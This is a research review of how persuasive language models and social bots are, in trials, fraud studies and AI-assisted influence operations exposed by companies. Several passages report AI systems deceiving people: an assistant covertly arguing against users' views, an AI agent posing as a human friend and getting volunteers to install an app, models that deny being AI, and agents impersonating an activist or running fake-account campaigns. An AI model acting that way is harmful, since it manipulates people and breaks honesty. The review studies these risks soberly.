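Language models and people were about equally persuasive, on average, in seven studies that compared them directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined these studies, which had 17,422 participants in total, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the language models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

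The results vary a lot around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. They tried to explain those differences by the type of model, the topic and whether people could reply, but 12 results are too few to separate the effects of so many factors.

One of the seven studies, by Bai and colleagues (2025), tested short written messages on policy, which resemble what a bot might post. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote the AI messages in two of its experiments, which had 600 and 1,008 participants. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) summarises the result as a tie between AI and human writers.

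Dönmez and Falenska had three older models answer posts from r/changemyview and compared the answers with human comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers thought the AI's answer was more likely to change the poster's mind, but they were guessing about someone else's reaction. Nearly all the AI answers included polite phrases that signal trust, such as "I understand your perspective", and readers may simply have liked those answers better.

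The meta-analysis is also dated, because its literature search ended in May 2025 and its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows the average change in political opinion compared with a non-political chat.

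| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

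The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

This limit matters for covert bots because an account that answers every comment within a second with 300 words of statistics will not pass as human for long. A bot may therefore have to be less persuasive to stay disguised, depending on the platform. Long comments are normal on r/changemyview, where the typical bot comment had 226 words. But even a slow, brief bot would match a champion debater, and one operator can run thousands of them.

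### Personalisation

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that bots will tailor their arguments to each person. A debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) provides some support for these warnings. GPT-4 changed opinions more than human opponents did when it had personal information about the other debater, but its advantage was smaller without that information. Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each comparison.

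Larger trials found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the researchers trained models to use it. On r/changemyview, the personalised bots won deltas at almost the same rate as the generic ones. PsyPost (2026) describes further trials in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message did.

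The last result conflicts with the clear advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation over a written message. The way the chatbots argued may explain the difference. In the trials that PsyPost describes, the least effective method was often motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people talk through their own reasons for change. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that fact-heavy conversations worked better than reflective ones.

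Every chatbot in these trials tailored its messages to some extent by replying to the person's own arguments. The evidence suggests only that also knowing a person's age, sex or party adds little. Operators may use such data mainly to find people who are undecided or likely to answer.

### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 trials retained 36% to 42% of the original change. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

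In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the same issues. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

A shift of two points after most of a year is impressive for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, but about six-sevenths of the effect had faded by then. An operator could compensate for the fading by starting conversations just before a vote or by talking to the same people again. Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it.

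### Persuasion in everyday use

All these trials guaranteed several minutes of a person's attention, which a bot on social media has to win. Participants had also agreed to take part, and in the trials by Lin and colleagues they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That knowledge is probably the least important difference, because AI labels mattered little in most experiments and the 2026 trials found large effects without telling people what they were talking to.

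Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of persuasion during ordinary use of an AI assistant. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

For eight weeks, one group used an assistant that covertly argued against each person's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used the normal assistant, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

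| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert arguments had little effect partly because they seldom came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers had chosen an issue related to jobs and money, and later added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

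Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the arguments. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. A passing remark may simply not be very persuasive. A typical covert conversation included 54 words about a basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

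A separate test on the same platform suggests that people's attention matters more than whether the attempt to persuade them is open. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those people's opinions of social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This attempt to persuade was not open either, yet its effect was about five times that of the covert arguments about a basic income. The comparison is approximate because the issues differed.

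People also rated the assistant used in the covert campaign as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that makes an assistant could lose customers this way, but the operator of a social bot can abandon an account and open another.

Social bots differ from assistants in other ways that could make them more or less persuasive. An assistant has to wait until its user raises a suitable topic, but a bot can search for people who are already arguing about it. But Velez and colleagues gave people a month to get used to the assistant and then paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, advantages that a stranger's reply on social media doesn't have.

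The response rate is therefore as important as the quality of the argument. In the field experiment by Askari and colleagues, fewer than one in a hundred of the bots' replies got a response. If the landlords' bots reply to 10,000 residents and get responses at the same rate, fewer than 100 residents will respond. Even if each of them has a full conversation and moves ten points against the rent cap, the average opinion among the 10,000 will move by less than a tenth of a point.

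That calculation is rough. A current model would almost certainly get more responses than the early one that Askari's bots used. Residents who only read the exchange might also change their minds. But the response rate would have to rise more than tenfold for the conversations alone to move average opinion by one point.

### Training people to resist

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game meant to make people harder to persuade, in which they play the part of a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the replies that human raters would prefer. In doing so, they see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details.

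The researchers randomly assigned people to play this game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. The first asked for donations to charity, the second tried to get money for no stated purpose, and the third promoted particular hotels. Among the 274 people in the analysis, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for those who had played the game. For example, if half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the players would be.

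The 95% interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true benefit could be very small or much larger. The game may have made people more discriminating rather than generally suspicious. Among those who paid, players gave more than the video group to the charity and less to the chatbot with no stated purpose, but the experiment was too small to be confident about these differences.

Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson and didn't measure political opinions. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Orchinik and Rand, which found that a brief lesson about AI also helps protect people from political persuasion. They also cite a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which language models became less persuasive when people thought the models were politically biased.

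That last finding fits the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where seeing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect. People talking to an official chatbot can ask who made it and what its makers want, but they have less reason to ask when a bot poses as a friendly neighbour. Researchers therefore still need to test whether such lessons work against bots that hide what they are.

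## Do bots get people to part with money?

Fraud is a clearer test of manipulation than politics because researchers can sometimes count payments, whereas votes are secret and opinions have to be measured with surveys. A fraudster also needs very few people to respond, so bots that are useless in an election may still make their operator rich. The evidence shows that fraud on social media is profitable, but it seldom shows whether bots or people carried it out.

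Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024), in *Give and Take*, measured how often cryptocurrency giveaway scams succeed. In these scams, scammers set up a website in the name of a celebrity or company, promise to double any cryptocurrency people send, and send nothing back. Cryptocurrency payments appear in a public record, so the researchers could look up what the scammers had received. They found 457,248 tweets, from 33,841 accounts, that linked to known scam sites. About one in 1,000 of these tweets led to a victim. For scam livestreams on YouTube, the rate was four victims per 100,000 views.

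The scammers took about $4.62 million from hundreds of people. If there were fewer than 1,000 victims, they lost more than $4,600 each on average. The accounts were not necessarily bots, though, because they posted an average of about 14 of the tweets each, which a person could easily do.

### Share prices

Fan, Talavera and Tran (2019), in *Social media bots and stock markets*, tested whether bots move the shares of large British companies. They collected 69.76 million tweets from August 2015 to July 2018 and analysed 55 companies that people often tweeted about. They identified bots using a rule similar to the one Gorodnichenko and colleagues used to study Brexit. The average company was named in 1,852 tweets a day, of which bots posted 97.

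Shares did slightly better on days when bots' tweets were more positive. If the estimates are in standard deviations, as they appear to be, a rise of one standard deviation in the bots' tone went with a return about 0.03 percentage points higher, or a third of a penny on a £10 share. The number of bot tweets had no detectable link with returns. It was linked to heavier trading and larger price swings within the day, but the number of human tweets was two to three times as strongly linked to both.

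The researchers also looked at days when bot tweets about a company suddenly surged.

| Type of surge | Price change that day | Price change over the next five trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bot tweets (328 cases) | +0.05% | −0.40% |
| Negative bot tweets (181 cases) | −0.24% | +0.35% |

Prices fell during the negative surges and recovered within a week, as they might if traders had overreacted to worthless information. But both changes were significant only at the lenient 10% level, which one comparison in ten would reach by chance. The positive surges did not significantly raise prices.

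Any effect within the day is even less certain. Fan, Talavera and Tran's 2018 draft, based on six months of five-minute prices, reported that bot tweets lowered returns for less than 30 minutes. The later version used three years of such prices and found no significant link between bot tweets and five-minute returns.

The same events may also have caused both the surges and the price changes. On 29 March 2017, the number of bot tweets naming Barclays jumped from 5 to 14,668, all negative, and the bank's shares lost more than 5% over the following week. The same day, Britain formally notified the EU that it was leaving, which gave investors a better reason than the tweets to worry about a British bank.

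Bots may react to prices. Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski (2026), in *Strategic bot activity in financial social media*, found that bots posted disproportionately about American shares that were already doing badly, especially after a fall. They conclude that bots intensify market stress, which is possible, but bots that post after a fall can't have caused that fall. Fan and colleagues tried to reduce the possibility that prices were driving the tweets by using only those posted before the market opened, and the links with trading and price swings remained. Overnight news could still have prompted both the tweets and the trades.

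These studies also don't show who was trading. Fan and colleagues suggest that small investors are more sensitive to tweets than institutions, but they had data on prices and trading volume, not on individual buyers. Some of the trades could have come from programs that scan Twitter, in which case the bots would have influenced other software instead of people.

### Cryptocurrency pumps

The price of an obscure cryptocurrency is much easier to move than that of a large bank's shares. In a pump-and-dump scheme, organisers who already own a coin get other people to buy it, then sell while the price is high. According to research reviewed in *PumpSense* (2026), prices have risen by more than 60% within minutes, and in extreme cases by over 1,800%. A year after a pump, prices had fallen by roughly 30%. Organisers and early buyers made most of the profit, while most ordinary traders lost money.

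Bots help recruit buyers for cryptocurrency pump-and-dump schemes. *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) examined Twitter accounts that shared invitations to channels on the messaging services Telegram and Discord. More than 56% of these accounts were bots or had been suspended. Of the invitations that bots shared, 93% led to Telegram channels involved in pump-and-dump schemes. The paper does not report how many people joined a channel because of a bot or how much they lost.

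Bots also promote a coin after a pump has started. *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021) describes a snowball effect, in which members of the organising group buy first and then praise the coin on social media without mentioning the scheme. As trading grows, bots with many followers post about the rising price, and websites list the coin among the day's biggest gainers. These bots may bring in the late buyers who lose the most, but they can't have caused the first jump in price.

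Other studies also found many bots without isolating their effect. *Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media* (2019) reports that most of the highly active accounts tweeting about cryptocurrencies were bots. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) cites work by Tian and Xie that linked bot-driven hype on Twitter to short-term price swings in newly launched coins. This correlation could also arise if bots promote coins that people are already excited about.

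The price jumps are therefore good evidence that organised groups can manipulate small markets, but weak evidence about bots. Members of these groups often know they are joining a pump and hope to sell before the others, so not everyone who loses money has been deceived. Trading programs may also buy once a price starts rising, and none of these studies separates their purchases from those made by people.

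### What the fox8 bots achieved

The fox8 network, made up of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, also promoted cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer (2023) found in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* that the accounts regularly linked to three websites that looked like news outlets but copied their articles from real ones. The sites also prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Many of the accounts posted stolen selfies to look like real people.

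The network does not seem to have had a large audience. Its accounts averaged 74 followers, and about 14 of those were other fox8 bots. The bots also replied to and retweeted one another, which would have inflated their engagement figures. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites.

Nobody knows how many people clicked on those links, installed the software or lost money, but the number of victims could have been very small. The accounts had posted about 150 tweets each, so 3% comes to roughly 5,000 links. If those links worked as often as the giveaway tweets, about five people would have fallen for them. The real number could be quite different because this was a different kind of scheme, and the operator may have had other ways to attract visitors.

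Botometer, a bot detector, rated nearly all the Fox8 accounts as human. But Yang and Menczer studied what the bots posted and whom they contacted, so their work can't show whether the bots made any money.

### A week of chatting with a person or an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance with someone, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, where trafficked workers write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the trust-building.

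Researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was actually an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Volunteers texted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Both partners tried to build trust, but the conversations remained platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

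| Outcome | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust, from three questionnaires | Higher (p = 0.007) | Lower |
| Volunteers who complied with the request | 46% | 18% |

The p-value means that chance alone would produce a difference in trust this large less than 1% of the time. The AI did best on emotional trust and sense of connection. It also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was not significant. Volunteers described the AI as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

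The result on compliance is less certain because it probably represents 10 people against 4. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the experiment does not show that AI outperforms experienced scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Most importantly, installing a free app is very different from handing over savings, so 46% is not an estimate of how many people an AI could defraud.

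Still, the AI kept up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect it. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. They may have noticed clues without realising what they meant, as scam victims often do. Asking directly would not have protected them either, since in a separate test three commercial models told to pose as a person never admitted to being an AI.

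### How much of the work real scammers automate

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mainly by text. A language model could plausibly take over much of this work. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages.

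None of the interviewees described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. Senior staff also took over when it was time to collect the money, since a mistake then could waste weeks of work. The interviews ended in 2025, and models may since have become cheaper than trafficked labour.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated scam. A network probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then continued the conversations, using ChatGPT and some automation, and pressed the men for larger and larger payments.

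The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers may exaggerate their results to impress their bosses. If the figures are right, they show that a partly automated scam can make money, but not how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded.

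Platforms report much larger figures, but these are even less informative about bots. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) describes a joint operation in which companies and police disrupted 1.4 million Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups linked to scam networks. Thai police arrested 63 people. In December, Meta (2026) said it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share intimate images unless the victim pays.

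Neither total separates automated accounts from those run by people. They also count accounts instead of victims, and one criminal may use hundreds of accounts without earning anything from most of them. The totals are evidence of a large fraud problem, but they don't show how much of it is due to bots or AI.

### A scammer's arithmetic and a campaign's

A response rate that is excellent for a scammer can be far too low for a political campaign. Suppose a scammer and the landlords' group from the rent-cap example each post 10,000 messages, and both succeed with one person per 1,000 messages, the rate Liu and colleagues found for giveaway tweets. Each scam victim loses $5,000. In the referendum, 200,000 people vote, and without the campaign the cap would win by 52% to 48%.

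| | Scammer | Landlords' campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who respond as intended | 10 | 10 |
| Result | $50,000 | The cap's lead shrinks from 8,000 votes to 7,980 |
| Messages needed to reach the goal | Enough to cover costs | About 4 million |

The scammer profits if the messages cost less than $50,000. The landlords gain nothing from their ten converts, because they need 4,001 people to switch sides.

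Changing a vote is a much smaller sacrifice for a resident than sending a stranger $5,000, so political messages might succeed more often. But even if they succeeded ten times as often, the landlords would need about 400,000 messages. The landlords also have to reach people who can vote in one city, support the cap and might change their minds before polling day, while a scammer can look for victims in any country at any time of year.

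Scammers can also succeed while ignoring nearly everyone. Those in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied dropped people who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and focused on the few who looked promising. An election campaign that did the same might completely convert a few lonely residents and still lose by thousands of votes. So evidence that a bot can defraud some people doesn't show that it can move public opinion.

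The difference shrinks when a vote is very close. If the cap were ahead by only 18 votes, the landlords' ten converts would defeat it. But the landlords would need luck to get such a close vote, while the scammer could make money from ten people in any week.

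## What have real campaigns run with AI achieved?

Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that companies exposed in 2026 reached very few real people. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. The main exceptions used accounts, broadcasters or news sites that already had an audience. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that caught the operations, and it measures how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

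### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can't easily survey the targets of a campaign while it is running, but they can track where its content goes. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts influence operations into six categories on that basis, and AI companies now use it to rate most of their cases.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that posted 15,000 tweets within minutes in 2017 and died out within hours |
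| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | "Spamouflage", a pro-Chinese network that got reactions only from its own accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | Tweets from two Russian troll accounts that the *Los Angeles Times* included in a 2017 article |
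| Five | Celebrities or politicians | A false claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik promoted and Donald Trump repeated in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose chair resigned after the emails leaked |

The scale approximates an operation's potential impact, so a high rating does not mean the operation worked. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo admits that he first thought the rallies were a success and later doubted it.

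The rating also depends on a campaign's most successful content, so a single newspaper article can move a campaign into Category Four even if nobody read its other 10,000 posts.

### Networks that started without an audience

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic rated eight of them, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

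Anthropic traced one of the Category Two operations to a French advertising agency that apparently worked for paying clients. The agency ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. It used Claude to write some articles and to rewrite others from real journalists' work, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network.

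Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience. That may only partly explain why it didn't have one. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, so the network had at least a few months, and it published about 127 articles per site on average. A new local newspaper might also struggle to find readers in that time, but the fake commenters don't seem to have helped much.

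Anthropic linked another Category Two operation, a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic again found no evidence that real communities had picked up the content.

The operator's own dashboard showed better results, with figures in the millions for one senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Even accurate figures would be poor evidence of a real audience, because the platform's users could set how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The dashboard's figures could therefore have included fake views that the client had paid for.

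Smaller operations did no better. In Kenya, one person used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic rated this operation Category One. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives the same rating to two sets of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement. Even if the data centre posts had spread widely, their effect would have been hard to separate from that of the real news stories they linked to.

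Some of the ratings also look too high. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because videos matching the operation's invented news stories appeared on several platforms. But Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which would make the operation Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

### Borrowed audiences

AI-written propaganda reached the most people when an established outlet distributed it. Anthropic banned four users who had used Claude to help edit material for Russian state media, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Some of their work ran on Sputnik's channels and at the news agency RIA Novosti, and at least one item was broadcast. Individual items did not always draw a large audience, though, and one Telegram post matching their work had about 2,000 views.

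The only operation that Anthropic put in Category Four supplied scripts to a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material, which Radio Lengo Songo broadcast daily on FM. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

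The station had its audience before anyone there used Claude, and it would presumably have broadcast pro-Russian stories anyway. AI made the material cheaper to produce, or let the same staff produce more of it. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show whether listeners found the material made with Claude more convincing than what the station's writers would have produced themselves.

OpenAI's February 2026 report on misuse allows a comparison between accounts with large and small audiences. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six X accounts then posted one each. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least popular, from an account with 827 followers, got 57 views.

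OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the tweets being written by an AI. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got roughly 2,600 times as many views. Followers therefore account for most of the gap, but the larger account also got three to four times as many views per follower. Six tweets are too few to show why, and one of them may simply have been more interesting.

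Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, had identified the same problem two years earlier. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main difficulty, getting content in front of people in a credible way.

Two other operations in OpenAI's February report got around that difficulty by placing articles on real news sites. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentinian outlets appear to have published some of its articles. The other operation probably came from Russia and produced commentary for African news sites. Many pieces carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist. His name appears on 53 articles.

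OpenAI put both operations at the low end of Category Four, above the Rybar operation with its 150,000-view tweet. On this scale, an article on a small news site counts for more than a tweet with a large audience, even if hardly anyone reads the article. OpenAI does not report readership figures, so we can't tell which operation reached more people.

Some operators tried to build an institution that people would trust. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the institute on social media, where typical posts got few views. Their Telegram channels did better, and most had 10,000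 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Campaigns aimed at a few people

An operator does not need a large audience to silence a critic. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked the model to edit status reports on campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to these reports, the campaigns involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on local computers.

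The campaigns mostly failed as public persuasion. According to one status report, the user's unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had more than 300 shares or comments. Operators often exaggerate their results, but this tally makes the unit look bad, so it is more believable than most. A campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister, did even worse. None of the campaign's YouTube videos found by OpenAI had more than four views.

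The same user claimed that harassment had made dissidents lose followers, post less or give up. The alleged methods included threats, forged documents and false complaints to platforms. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims. It found that X had restricted one named target's account, but could not establish that the campaign was the cause. If the claims are true, the campaigns changed their targets' behaviour, which none of the fake news networks seems to have done. But they would have done so through intimidation, and human staff did much of the work.

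Another operation tried to exploit personal trust. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The agent also helped send a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once.

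Anthropic put this operation in Category Two because its content had not spread beyond the group's own media and accounts. That rating is correct under the rules but doesn't reflect the purpose of the impersonation. In controlled trials, conversations with a language model shifted opinions more than short messages did. A message from a friend also probably gets more attention than one from a stranger. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral, but not those that work through relationships or by joining a community, and proposes a framework that would cover both. Measuring the effect of the Telegram conversations, however, would also require finding out what the activist's contacts believed before and after them.

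### Campaigns run by AI agents

In most of these cases, people directed the campaign and used AI to write or organise the material. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a more automated method. According to US officials and security researchers, groups in Iran, China and Israel built AI agents from Chinese models that anyone can download. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts, with little human involvement.

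The officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. They and the researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. They also called the campaigns crude.

The clearest sign of an audience comes from Iran. Its agents posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to the *Times* investigation. Some of those followers may have been bots, and the total isn't exceptional. The 1,140 bots of the fox8 network had a similar number of followers combined in 2023.

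One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts and joined online discussions of Israel's national election, posting both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that it had been testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in order to improve detection.

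The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them over to agents, but Sellek said only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

Posting on both sides of an election could be a test or an attempt to inflame the debate, so it doesn't show what IntelEye was doing. Sellek's account of the results isn't independent, since a company that denies running influence campaigns has a reason to say its bots influenced nobody. Still, the officials and researchers do not seem to have claimed a large effect.

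Meta had already reported some of this activity in August 2026, according to the *Times*. It called such groups' use of AI a "technically significant development" and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns, but gave no details of them. Meta's statement is evidence that operators have automated more of their work, but not that their campaigns have become more effective.

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system for profiling people and generating posts tailored to them. They refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and to files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but they do not show that anyone ran a campaign against the politicians on file or that the system changed voters' opinions.

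### What takedown reports miss

Companies can only report the operations they catch. Suppose ten out of 100 campaigns build a real audience. If companies catch two of those ten and 54 of the 90 failures, one in 28 exposed campaigns will have succeeded, although the true rate is one in ten. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't infer how often hidden campaigns succeed from the poor results of exposed ones.

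The known cases could also make AI campaigns look more successful than they usually are. Platforms, journalists and political opponents have many chances to notice a campaign with millions of readers, but one that nobody reads may never be investigated. Large successes are therefore less likely to stay hidden than small ones. A success is harder to detect in private conversations, like those on Telegram, because they leave few public traces.

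Companies do not publish a random sample of the campaigns they catch, either. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases to publish. If even these achieved little, typical campaigns probably achieved less. But Anthropic may have chosen the published cases for their methods, in which case they could be no more effective than the rest.

Anthropic can often see an operation while its operators are still planning it, and some campaigns had no audience because Anthropic stopped them first. Their failure is evidence that the intervention worked, but it doesn't show that the campaigns would have been harmless. AI companies also have an interest in saying that they acted in time. Once content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and information from other companies to find out what happened to it.

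No single company sees everything an operator does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Both companies may miss operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, for example, the operators appear to have gone ahead without it.

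Even complete data on views and shares would not show what would have happened without the campaign. *Maps Without Destinations* (SKEMA Publika, 2026) considers this counterfactual essential to any rigorous assessment of influence, but none of the companies estimated it. DiResta notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that whether AI campaigns affect public opinion is still unresolved.

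Researchers could repeat the kind of survey they used to study the Russian trolls of 2016 if platforms gave them lists of the accounts used in AI-run campaigns. But most of the campaigns that companies have exposed had such small audiences that a survey of 1,500 people might not include anyone who had seen one of the posts.

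## What do these results imply for more capable AI agents?

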